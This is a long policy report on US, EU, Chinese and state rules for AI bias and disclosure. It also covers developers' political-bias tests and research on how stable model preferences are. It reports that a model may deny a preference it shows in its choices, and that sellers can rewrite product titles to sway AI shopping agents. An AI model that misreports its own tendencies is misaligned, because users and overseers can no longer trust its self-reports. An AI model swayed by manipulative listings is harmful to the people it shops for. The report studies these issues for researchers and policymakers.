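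The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, spent most of the year rewriting a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the executive order. It banned intentionally encoded partisan judgements without repeating the order's exception for those that users could readily discover. It also let the government request documents on "known biases", including commercial and personal ones, so an agency could have asked whether a travel assistant favoured a particular political party or hotel chain.

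Industry heavily criticized the draft. A second draft, published in June, protected trade secrets and model weights and required the government to explain any finding of non-compliance (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA issued the final wording at the end of September. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that most references to "unbiased AI principles" had disappeared.

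| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favour of dogmas | Ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements removed |
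| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, and only if the vendor fails to fix the problem after written notice | No more than 25 per cent of the affected order |

If the agency cancelled a $400,000 order for cause, the logistics company would therefore owe at most $100,000 towards the cost of removing the assistant. A vendor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias. To do this reliably, the company would have to test the assistant after each model update or depend on the developer to warn it of such changes.

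The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November. The clause applies where the language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, so it could well cover the freight assistant. Like the memorandum, it does not cover the company's internal CV ranking.

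The government still demands evidence of neutrality, but in a weaker form. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that vendors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists the principles. The government can also run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The executive order still binds agencies, regardless of GSA's wording.

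Enforcement has been less visible. In March 2026, Hickok complained that the administration had not acted on Grok, despite a warning from civil society groups, including Hickok's own, that the model was neither objective nor neutral. xAI signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, before the memorandum existed. Agencies need to update such contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend them.

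The government did act against Anthropic, but over how it could use the company's model, not whether the model's answers favoured a party. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department disagreed about permitted uses.

### How developers measure political bias

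An agency that asks for bias tests will probably receive the developer's results. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their bias-testing methods in autumn 2025, and the two sets of methods measure different things.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral question to charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased). It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

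OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

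For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making the same kind of request from opposite political sides. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Anthropic reported the shares of pairs that counted as even-handed.

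| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Two competitors' models scored above both of Anthropic's, even though the grader was a Claude model and may have been biased towards its own style. The differences among the top four are too small to support a ranking, and the developers have since replaced all these models. Both companies also concentrated on American politics, so a Canadian buyer would learn little from either set of results.

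The logistics company could run a small test of the same kind on its freight assistant. Suppose it sends these two prompts, each in a new conversation:

- "Write a 200-word briefing arguing that the dockworkers' strike was justified."
- "Write a 200-word briefing arguing that the dockworkers' strike was not justified."

The assistant answers the first request with three arguments and supporting figures, and the second with one argument and a warning that many economists disagree. As with the paired CVs, the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the two answers. Refusing both requests would have been balanced but useless to the agency, so a good test counts refusals separately.

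A single percentage can hide the direction of a lean. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *a* the number in which the left-leaning request got the better answer, and *b* the number in which the right-leaning request did. Then

Even-handedness = (*n* − *a* − *b*) / *n*

Net lean = (*a* − *b*) / *n*.

Suppose the company runs 200 pairs and finds 12 uneven ones. Even-handedness is 94 per cent whether the 12 split six and six or eleven and one between the two sides, but the net lean is zero in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. The agency is asking about the lean, so a vendor should report both figures.

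The company should also test the finished assistant instead of relying on the developer's score for the model, because the company's system prompt and the news articles or shipping data that the assistant retrieves could change the answers. A model that gave equally opinionated answers to both sides would pass a paired test such as Anthropic's, but OpenAI's method would mark down each answer for expressing an opinion.

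### Objections to the neutrality rule

Critics from different camps object that nobody has defined neutrality. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should evaluate models for bias, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The published tests supply working definitions, but each involves a choice. Anthropic's method treats answers of equal quality to both sides as fair, which works for questions of values, such as whether a strike was justified, but works badly when one side has the facts wrong. A model that defended a false claim about vaccines as fully as a true one would be even-handed but would violate the truth-seeking principle. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and people often disagree politically about that.

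Hickok adds that language models give different answers to the same prompt and have no mechanism for determining what is factual. The second claim is too strong for products that retrieve and cite documents, a feature the memorandum invites agencies to ask about. Answers do vary, so one embarrassing screenshot is weak evidence of a model's general tendency, but testers can measure the variation by repeating each prompt and reporting rates. The reporting channels the memorandum requires will mostly collect single examples of this kind, so an agency should treat these reports as reasons to run a test, not as test results.

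Companies that resell models have a more practical complaint. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which wrote that contractors in such roles generally "cannot … guarantee model neutrality". Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does. BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the clause largely to model developers. The final clause addresses much of this by requiring reasonable efforts instead of a guarantee. The logistics company can control its own prompt, test the assistant and choose a different model if the results are bad, so asking it to do at least that much seems fair.

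The most serious objection is that a government demanding neutrality may impose its own viewpoint. The executive order names only one ideology, DEI, and includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Social scientists study both, so a vendor might reasonably wonder whether an accurate summary of their research would count against its model. At the signing, Trump declared that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A vendor that wanted to keep its contracts could decide that leaning towards the administration was safer than staying neutral.

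Supporters can reply that the order answered real cases in which developers had adjusted outputs for social ends, and that its general wording also forbids a right-wing slant. The order directs the budget office to give vendors latitude, and a company that dislikes the terms can still sell to everyone else. GSA also removed the reference to DEI from its clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised the earlier drafts, told Will that the final version left less opportunity for "political weaponization", but that some officials might still try to pressure a vendor. The objection would be much weaker if agencies published their tests and applied them to every supplier, including those on good terms with the administration. GSA's first draft instead let the government keep its benchmarks secret.

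### China's official content test

In China, the state specifies which answers are acceptable. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out how to test for this. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and damaging the country's image. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

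The American rules are much narrower, covering what the government buys rather than what the public may use, and they do not list correct political answers. A vendor can also satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a judgement, whereas disclosure would not make a forbidden answer from a Chinese service acceptable. But the Chinese standard is clearer about what counts as passing, since neither the executive order nor M-26-04 sets a score the freight assistant would have to reach.

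## The case against compulsory documentation

xAI and the US government object to state legislatures deciding what a company must write about its model. xAI has published Grok's prompts, but it has sued two states over laws that would make it publish other information. The US government has joined one of those lawsuits, although it asks its own suppliers for evidence of neutrality. Other critics doubt that the required documents are worth their cost, or that anyone reads them.

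### Compelled speech and trade secrets

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information about its product regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. The outcome depends heavily on which of three standards the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three standards as follows.

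| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

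Companies that challenge disclosure laws rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. California had required social media companies to report on how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It suggested that a state could still make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. By the same reasoning, a law requiring a developer to publish the model specification it already uses should be easier to defend than one requiring a report on how its model treats race.

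xAI cited the decision in April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's original 2024 act. That act would have made developers tell deployers how they had tested a model for discrimination and what they had done about it. They would also have had to publish a summary and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their system had probably caused discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that these duties force the company to discuss a contested subject in the state's terms. The act's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so a company that rejected this distinction would still have had to report on itself by it.

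The complaint adds that the duties are unnecessary because developers and academics already publish "functionally identical information". xAI's own record is weak support for this claim. The complaint cites xAI's tests for sycophancy in documents such as the Grok 4.1 model card, but Hickok criticised that card for leaving out bias. An employer would have learned nothing from it about how the model treats job applicants.

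xAI is more persuasive when it says that Colorado could test models itself and publish the results. A regulator can send pairs of CVs to Grok, as Gao and colleagues did with other models, without relying on the developer's honesty. But it could not reproduce a vendor's private prompt or an employer's instructions, and tests do not show what the developer intended. xAI itself gives a reason to want that information, since its complaint opens with a warning that whoever controls the dominant models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'".

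The federal government joined the case two weeks after xAI filed it. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government predicts that deployers who must monitor disparities will adjust their systems until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This is a reasonable worry about raw differences in outcomes, which may reflect differences in qualifications. It applies less to matched-pair tests. If a model rates the same CV lower when the name on it is typical of Black Americans, correcting the model makes the treatment more equal.

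Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, so much of the complaint attacks provisions that no longer exist. But the lawsuit continues, and it has already weakened the replacement. In April the court barred the attorney general from enforcing or investigating violations of the old act or its replacement that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the rules were proposed on 11 August and a hearing was set for 26 October. The docket showed no injunction request by mid-November.

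Colorado employers will therefore owe applicants the new disclosures from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to act against those who fail to provide them. Read literally, the order also prevents the attorney general from acting after the stay ends on violations committed during this period. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the arrangement as an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, which would still allow enforcement against other companies. The order is not limited to xAI, but the logistics company would be taking a risk if it skipped its notices on that basis.

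xAI's other lawsuit concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence what models say, but he found nothing in the law to support this. He also thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

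California won narrowly. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* standard rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the court had more evidence. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a decision before the end of 2026.

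The AB 2013 case also concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. xAI argues that its choice of training data is valuable because competitors do not know it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, replies that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries. If California accepts these, xAI would probably have to show that its own summary would reveal more. Its claim may be stronger for older models, because the law covers models released as far back as January 2022, when developers had no reason to expect such a duty. California's SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

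The posted summaries are weaker evidence for disclosure than they appear. Sokhansanj describes them as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If a summary is vague enough to protect every secret, it may not help an employer find out why a model favours certain applicants.

A broad ruling in the appeal could undermine disclosure laws beyond California. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting the state, although the institute usually defends free speech against governments. The institute argues that governments need room to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

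Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A recent decision on climate disclosure is at least consistent with that advice. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose their own emissions but temporarily blocked it from requiring disclosure of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

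Requirements to list training data are relatively safe in court but reveal little about whom a model favours, while requirements to assess bias are more useful but more vulnerable to legal challenge. A legislature could try to avoid this problem by specifying a test and requiring companies to report a count, such as the number of CV pairs in which changing the name changed the model's answer. The count would be a fact, but companies could still argue that the choice of test expresses the state's opinion.

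### Cost and unreadiness

The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to turn such phrases into methods that engineers can follow. A vendor that follows the official standards can presume that its product complies. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and several member states were late appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. Supporters of the delay argued that without it, a vendor might pay for one set of tests and documents and then find that the final standard required another.

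When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. An established vendor could afford that. But the estimate predates the widespread use of large language models in such products, and a vendor now has to test how its product behaves with many prompts and after each change of model.

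European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other groups condemned the wider package of changes as a rollback of people's rights. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities made a narrower criticism, asking legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Their criticism seems right. A vendor may need a standard to know which accuracy test to run, but it doesn't need one to write down the model version, its own prompt and the results of any tests it has already done. The missing standards justified postponing part of the vendor's file, but they hardly justified postponing the employer's instructions for use.

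Critics of Colorado's 2024 AI act objected more to the amount of work it required than to missing standards. According to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), they called the act unworkable and said it would hold back innovation and burden smaller companies most. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations as he signed it, and Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have enforced it, later called it "really problematic". In 2025 the legislature delayed the act to June 2026, and in May 2026 it voted by large majorities to replace it. The new act dropped the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programmes.

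The complaint about smaller companies was only partly fair, because the 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments but gave small vendors no such exemption. Had it not been repealed, the act would also have entitled rejected applicants to the principal reasons for the decision.

The loss of the duty of care may matter even more for finding out about AI preferences. The duty covered risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", so a vendor that never tested its product could still have been at fault. The replacement covers only known limitations, so a vendor can avoid having anything to report by not testing. Colorado repealed the assessment requirement before any company had to carry one out, so no one knows whether the assessments would have justified their cost.

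### Conflicting state rules

Suppose the logistics company uses the same screening product to recruit in Denver, Los Angeles and New York. Each place has its own test for whether the law covers the ranking. If recruiters change how carefully they read CVs, one law may stop applying to the company while another still does. A large employer can pay lawyers to work this out, but a start-up selling the product may decide not to enter some states.

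President Trump made this argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025, objecting to a "patchwork" of state laws and calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order names Colorado's 2024 act and, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), states that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results". On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the attorney general's instruction quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by 11 March.

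xAI made a related complaint about Colorado's reach. The 2024 act applied whenever an AI system helped decide something important about a Colorado resident. PPC Land gives the complaint's example of a resident who visits a health-care company's office in another state. A developer in California could then be liable in Colorado for a decision made in neither state.

Requirements differ between jurisdictions, but the documents they call for overlap more than the decisions they cover. Even Colorado's act and the EU's Article 13 require much the same information from a vendor, so it could write one core file and add what each jurisdiction requires. Applicants' differing rights, such as human review in Colorado and the opt-out in California, are harder to combine.

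An executive order also cannot repeal a state law. The task force must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed few AI rules that a state law could conflict with. Attempts to override state AI laws through federal legislation have failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

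The argument for uniformity supports a single national disclosure duty as much as it supports having no duty. The December order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. In the House of Representatives, members of both parties have introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers of high-impact models to disclose where their training data came from, how they trained the models and whether they collect users' data. Like AB 2013, the bill mainly covers how developers make a model rather than how the model treats people.

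Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Congress is now less likely to cancel state rules without replacing them, but strong national disclosure duties would still need President Trump's signature. The most plausible compromise would create some national duties and end some state ones. The logistics company can't count on that compromise yet, and will probably have to deal with each state separately for at least part of 2027.

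### Disclosure that nobody makes or reads

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails, whatever the subject. Legislators like it because it seems cheap, but companies produce the documents badly, and the people they are meant to help do not read or cannot use them. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of this claim for AI in hiring.

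Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that selects candidates,

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

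Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without these documents is breaking the law or is exempt.

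Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that good, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not cover its tool. The published audits therefore cannot show how hiring tools in general treat applicants in the city.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's information line, and three-quarters of them never reached the right department.

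These results mostly reflect a law that lets companies decide whether it applies to them and relies on complaints for enforcement. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to complain. The difference between one case and 17 also suggests that competent inspectors could have enforced the existing law better. A clearer definition and a duty to file every audit with the city would have exposed many of the missing documents. Colorado's broader test, which expressly includes ranking, gives companies fewer excuses for deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

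But better drafting would not answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider completely. The students found that the documents were often hard to find and use even where employers had published them. The impact ratio can also fail to reveal a model's racial preference. Gao and colleagues measured a 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo. If a model with that gap advanced 50 per cent of White-named candidates, it would advance 47.88 per cent of otherwise identical Black-named candidates. The ratio would be about 0.96, which looks reassuring even though the model treats identical people differently. In a real applicant pool, a low ratio could equally reflect differences in experience. An employer could therefore comply fully with Local Law 144 and still be unable to tell the regulator whether its model had a racial preference.

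American health care is a different test because the documents go to professional buyers and users. A federal rule finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to provide what officials call an "AI model card" for predictive tools supplied with the software. The card covers topics including the tool's purpose, how its developer built and validated it, and how the developer tried to ensure it was fair. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such records.

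The requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, and about a year later the health department proposed to abolish it. The proposal, HTI-5, would "fully remove" the model-card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, along with more than half of the programme's other certification criteria. The department wants to reduce costs for developers and providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says the department also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

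One year was a short time to demonstrate clinical utility. Clinical utility is also a strange measure for a document that may be most useful before a patient arrives, when a hospital decides which product to buy or whether to switch a feature on. A doctor who never opens the document can still benefit if a purchasing committee has read it. The Regulatory Review objects that the government is weakening oversight while two-thirds of clinicians use AI and studies of language models in clinical decision support estimate that 8 to 20 per cent of answers contain invented information. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026.

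## Whether models have preferences stable enough to document

Hospitals that choose software by its model card, and employers that rely on a vendor's instructions for use, depend on the software to keep behaving as described. If a language model's choices changed with every rewording of a question, a document about its preferences would record only the result of one test. Since early 2025, researchers have found that some preferences persist when the form of the question changes, while others disappear.

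### How researchers measure a preference

The most common way to test a model's preferences is to make it choose between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because order can affect the answer.

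The researchers then gave each outcome a utility score, a number that is higher the more the model favours that outcome. Their statistical model assumes that the score varies a little from one answer to the next. The chance that the model chooses A over B is

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*m*(A) − *m*(B)) / √(*v*(A) + *v*(B))),

where *m* is an option's average score, *v* is the variance of that score, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Two options with the same average score each have a 50 per cent chance.

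Suppose the logistics company's model compares three candidates for the supervisor's post: a shift leader, an army officer and a recent graduate. It chooses the shift leader over the officer in 73 of 100 trials, and the officer over the graduate in 73 of 100. If every variance is 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and average scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 fit both results, because each pair differs by 0.6 and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73. The model should then choose the shift leader over the graduate in about 88 of 100 trials, because their scores differ by 1.2 and Φ(1.2) is about 0.88.

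If the company tries this pair and gets 86, the scores describe the model well. If the model instead chooses the graduate in 60 trials, its preferences are circular, and no set of scores can fit them. Researchers check for consistency by predicting choices they left out of the calculation and by counting circular preferences.

A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent when its results are averaged over both orders, because it chooses each option half the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, warns against mistaking this pattern for indifference. A tester should therefore also report the results for each order separately.

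Matched-pair tests, such as those that change only the name on a CV, need no utility scores, but they do need many pairs. If *d* is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different answers, *g* is the gap in favour of one group and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is about

√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*).

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, *d* was 5.8 per cent and *g* was 2.12 percentage points. The standard error of *g* is about 0.15 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. An employer that tested only 500 pairs would have had a standard error of about 1.1 points and could easily have missed the gap. To measure a gap like this to within 1 point either way, with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 2,200 pairs.

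### Consistent choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that larger ones chose more consistently. The largest had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's rankings stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options, translated everything into six other languages or placed the questions after long passages of software code.

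Developers are unlikely to have intended some of these preferences. The researchers compared different numbers of lives saved in different countries and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly, so a company cannot document a model's preferences just by asking the model.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, the fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that were not used to calculate them. The lowest figure for any model and topic was 88.9 per cent. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in the models of 2024 therefore also appears in these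 newer models.

### Choices that depend on the question

The results of the comparison of lives change greatly when the model can decline to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about pairs of countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it gave that answer for every pair. The researchers concluded that a model's answers depend largely on how the tester asks.

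The forced choice is still meaningful for a product that ranks CVs, because a test without a neutral answer resembles the product's real task of putting somebody first. A product that checks each applicant separately against a list of requirements can pass two equal candidates. An employer should use the test that matches how its product gives answers.

Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to hiring. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters so that the two letters in each pair expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Five models rated 600 pairs. The researchers varied the rating scale, whether the models saw the letters together or separately, whether the models had to give reasons first, and whether they were assigned the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach.

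Asking for reasons made the largest difference, with an effect size of 0.77 (based on the gap between average ratings) for letters that stressed long-term or short-term thinking. Showing the same letters separately instead of together had an effect size of only 0.05. Chance could explain the difference in 10 of the 24 comparisons. A vendor that switches on a model's reasoning may therefore change which letters the model favours, but will not necessarily do so.

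These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who changed the wording of the questions but always required a choice between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues changed the answers available to the model and what it had to do before answering. A ranking of 500 outcomes can also stay much the same overall while many individual answers change.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets a harder test. If a model prefers an applicant with two years' experience to a rival, it should still prefer her if she has three. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each step making an outcome more desirable, and compared every step with 30 other statements. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. But when they compared the steps with the other statements, their preference for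 the steps held steady or rose all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases.

Consistency scores ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model with no post-training to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3 per cent and the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent, both with reasoning. Topic mattered more than size, as models with reasoning scored 89 per cent on statements about life and species but 39 per cent on personal freedom.

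This standard is very strict, because each point on a ladder is based on 20 answers and a single answer can break the order. Under a looser test, the choices showed a clear trend in 77 per cent of cases. So the direction of a preference is usually more reliable than its exact strength. An employer might be able to say that its model favours experience, but not how many months of experience make up for a missing certificate.

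A model's numerical judgements can be inconsistent even when it is applying someone else's preferences, as a screening product does for an employer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a person's description of what they want into numerical judgements. It finds that no single stable set of dollar values could explain both the models' judgements about single items and those about pairs of offers.

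A model's consistent preference may also have no effect on its other work. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome the model had been promised preferred the work done for the favoured one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models were able to do better. A model's choices between causes are therefore a poor guide to how well it will write a report.

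### Shopping agents

A booking or purchasing assistant's main job is choosing, so testing its choices measures the behaviour its users care about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products per page in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, and asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person. They used 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types.

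The table shows how one change would alter a model's 10 per cent chance of choosing a product, based on the estimated effects.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

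All three models favoured cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would. They also favoured products in the top row, although a product's position does not indicate its quality. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 and only weakened the effect for Gemini. The position effect persisted when the models received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page.

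Position matters less in some tests. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect as the price difference needed to cancel it out. That difference was at most 3.2 per cent for models whose choices depended heavily on price, but 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for two models whose choices depended little on price. A company therefore can't apply one model's figure to another. The logistics company could check for a similar effect in recruitment by shuffling the CVs and running the ranking again.

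Sellers can exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's title to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. A disclosed preference could therefore go out of date partly because people respond to it.

### Résumés written by the model that judges them

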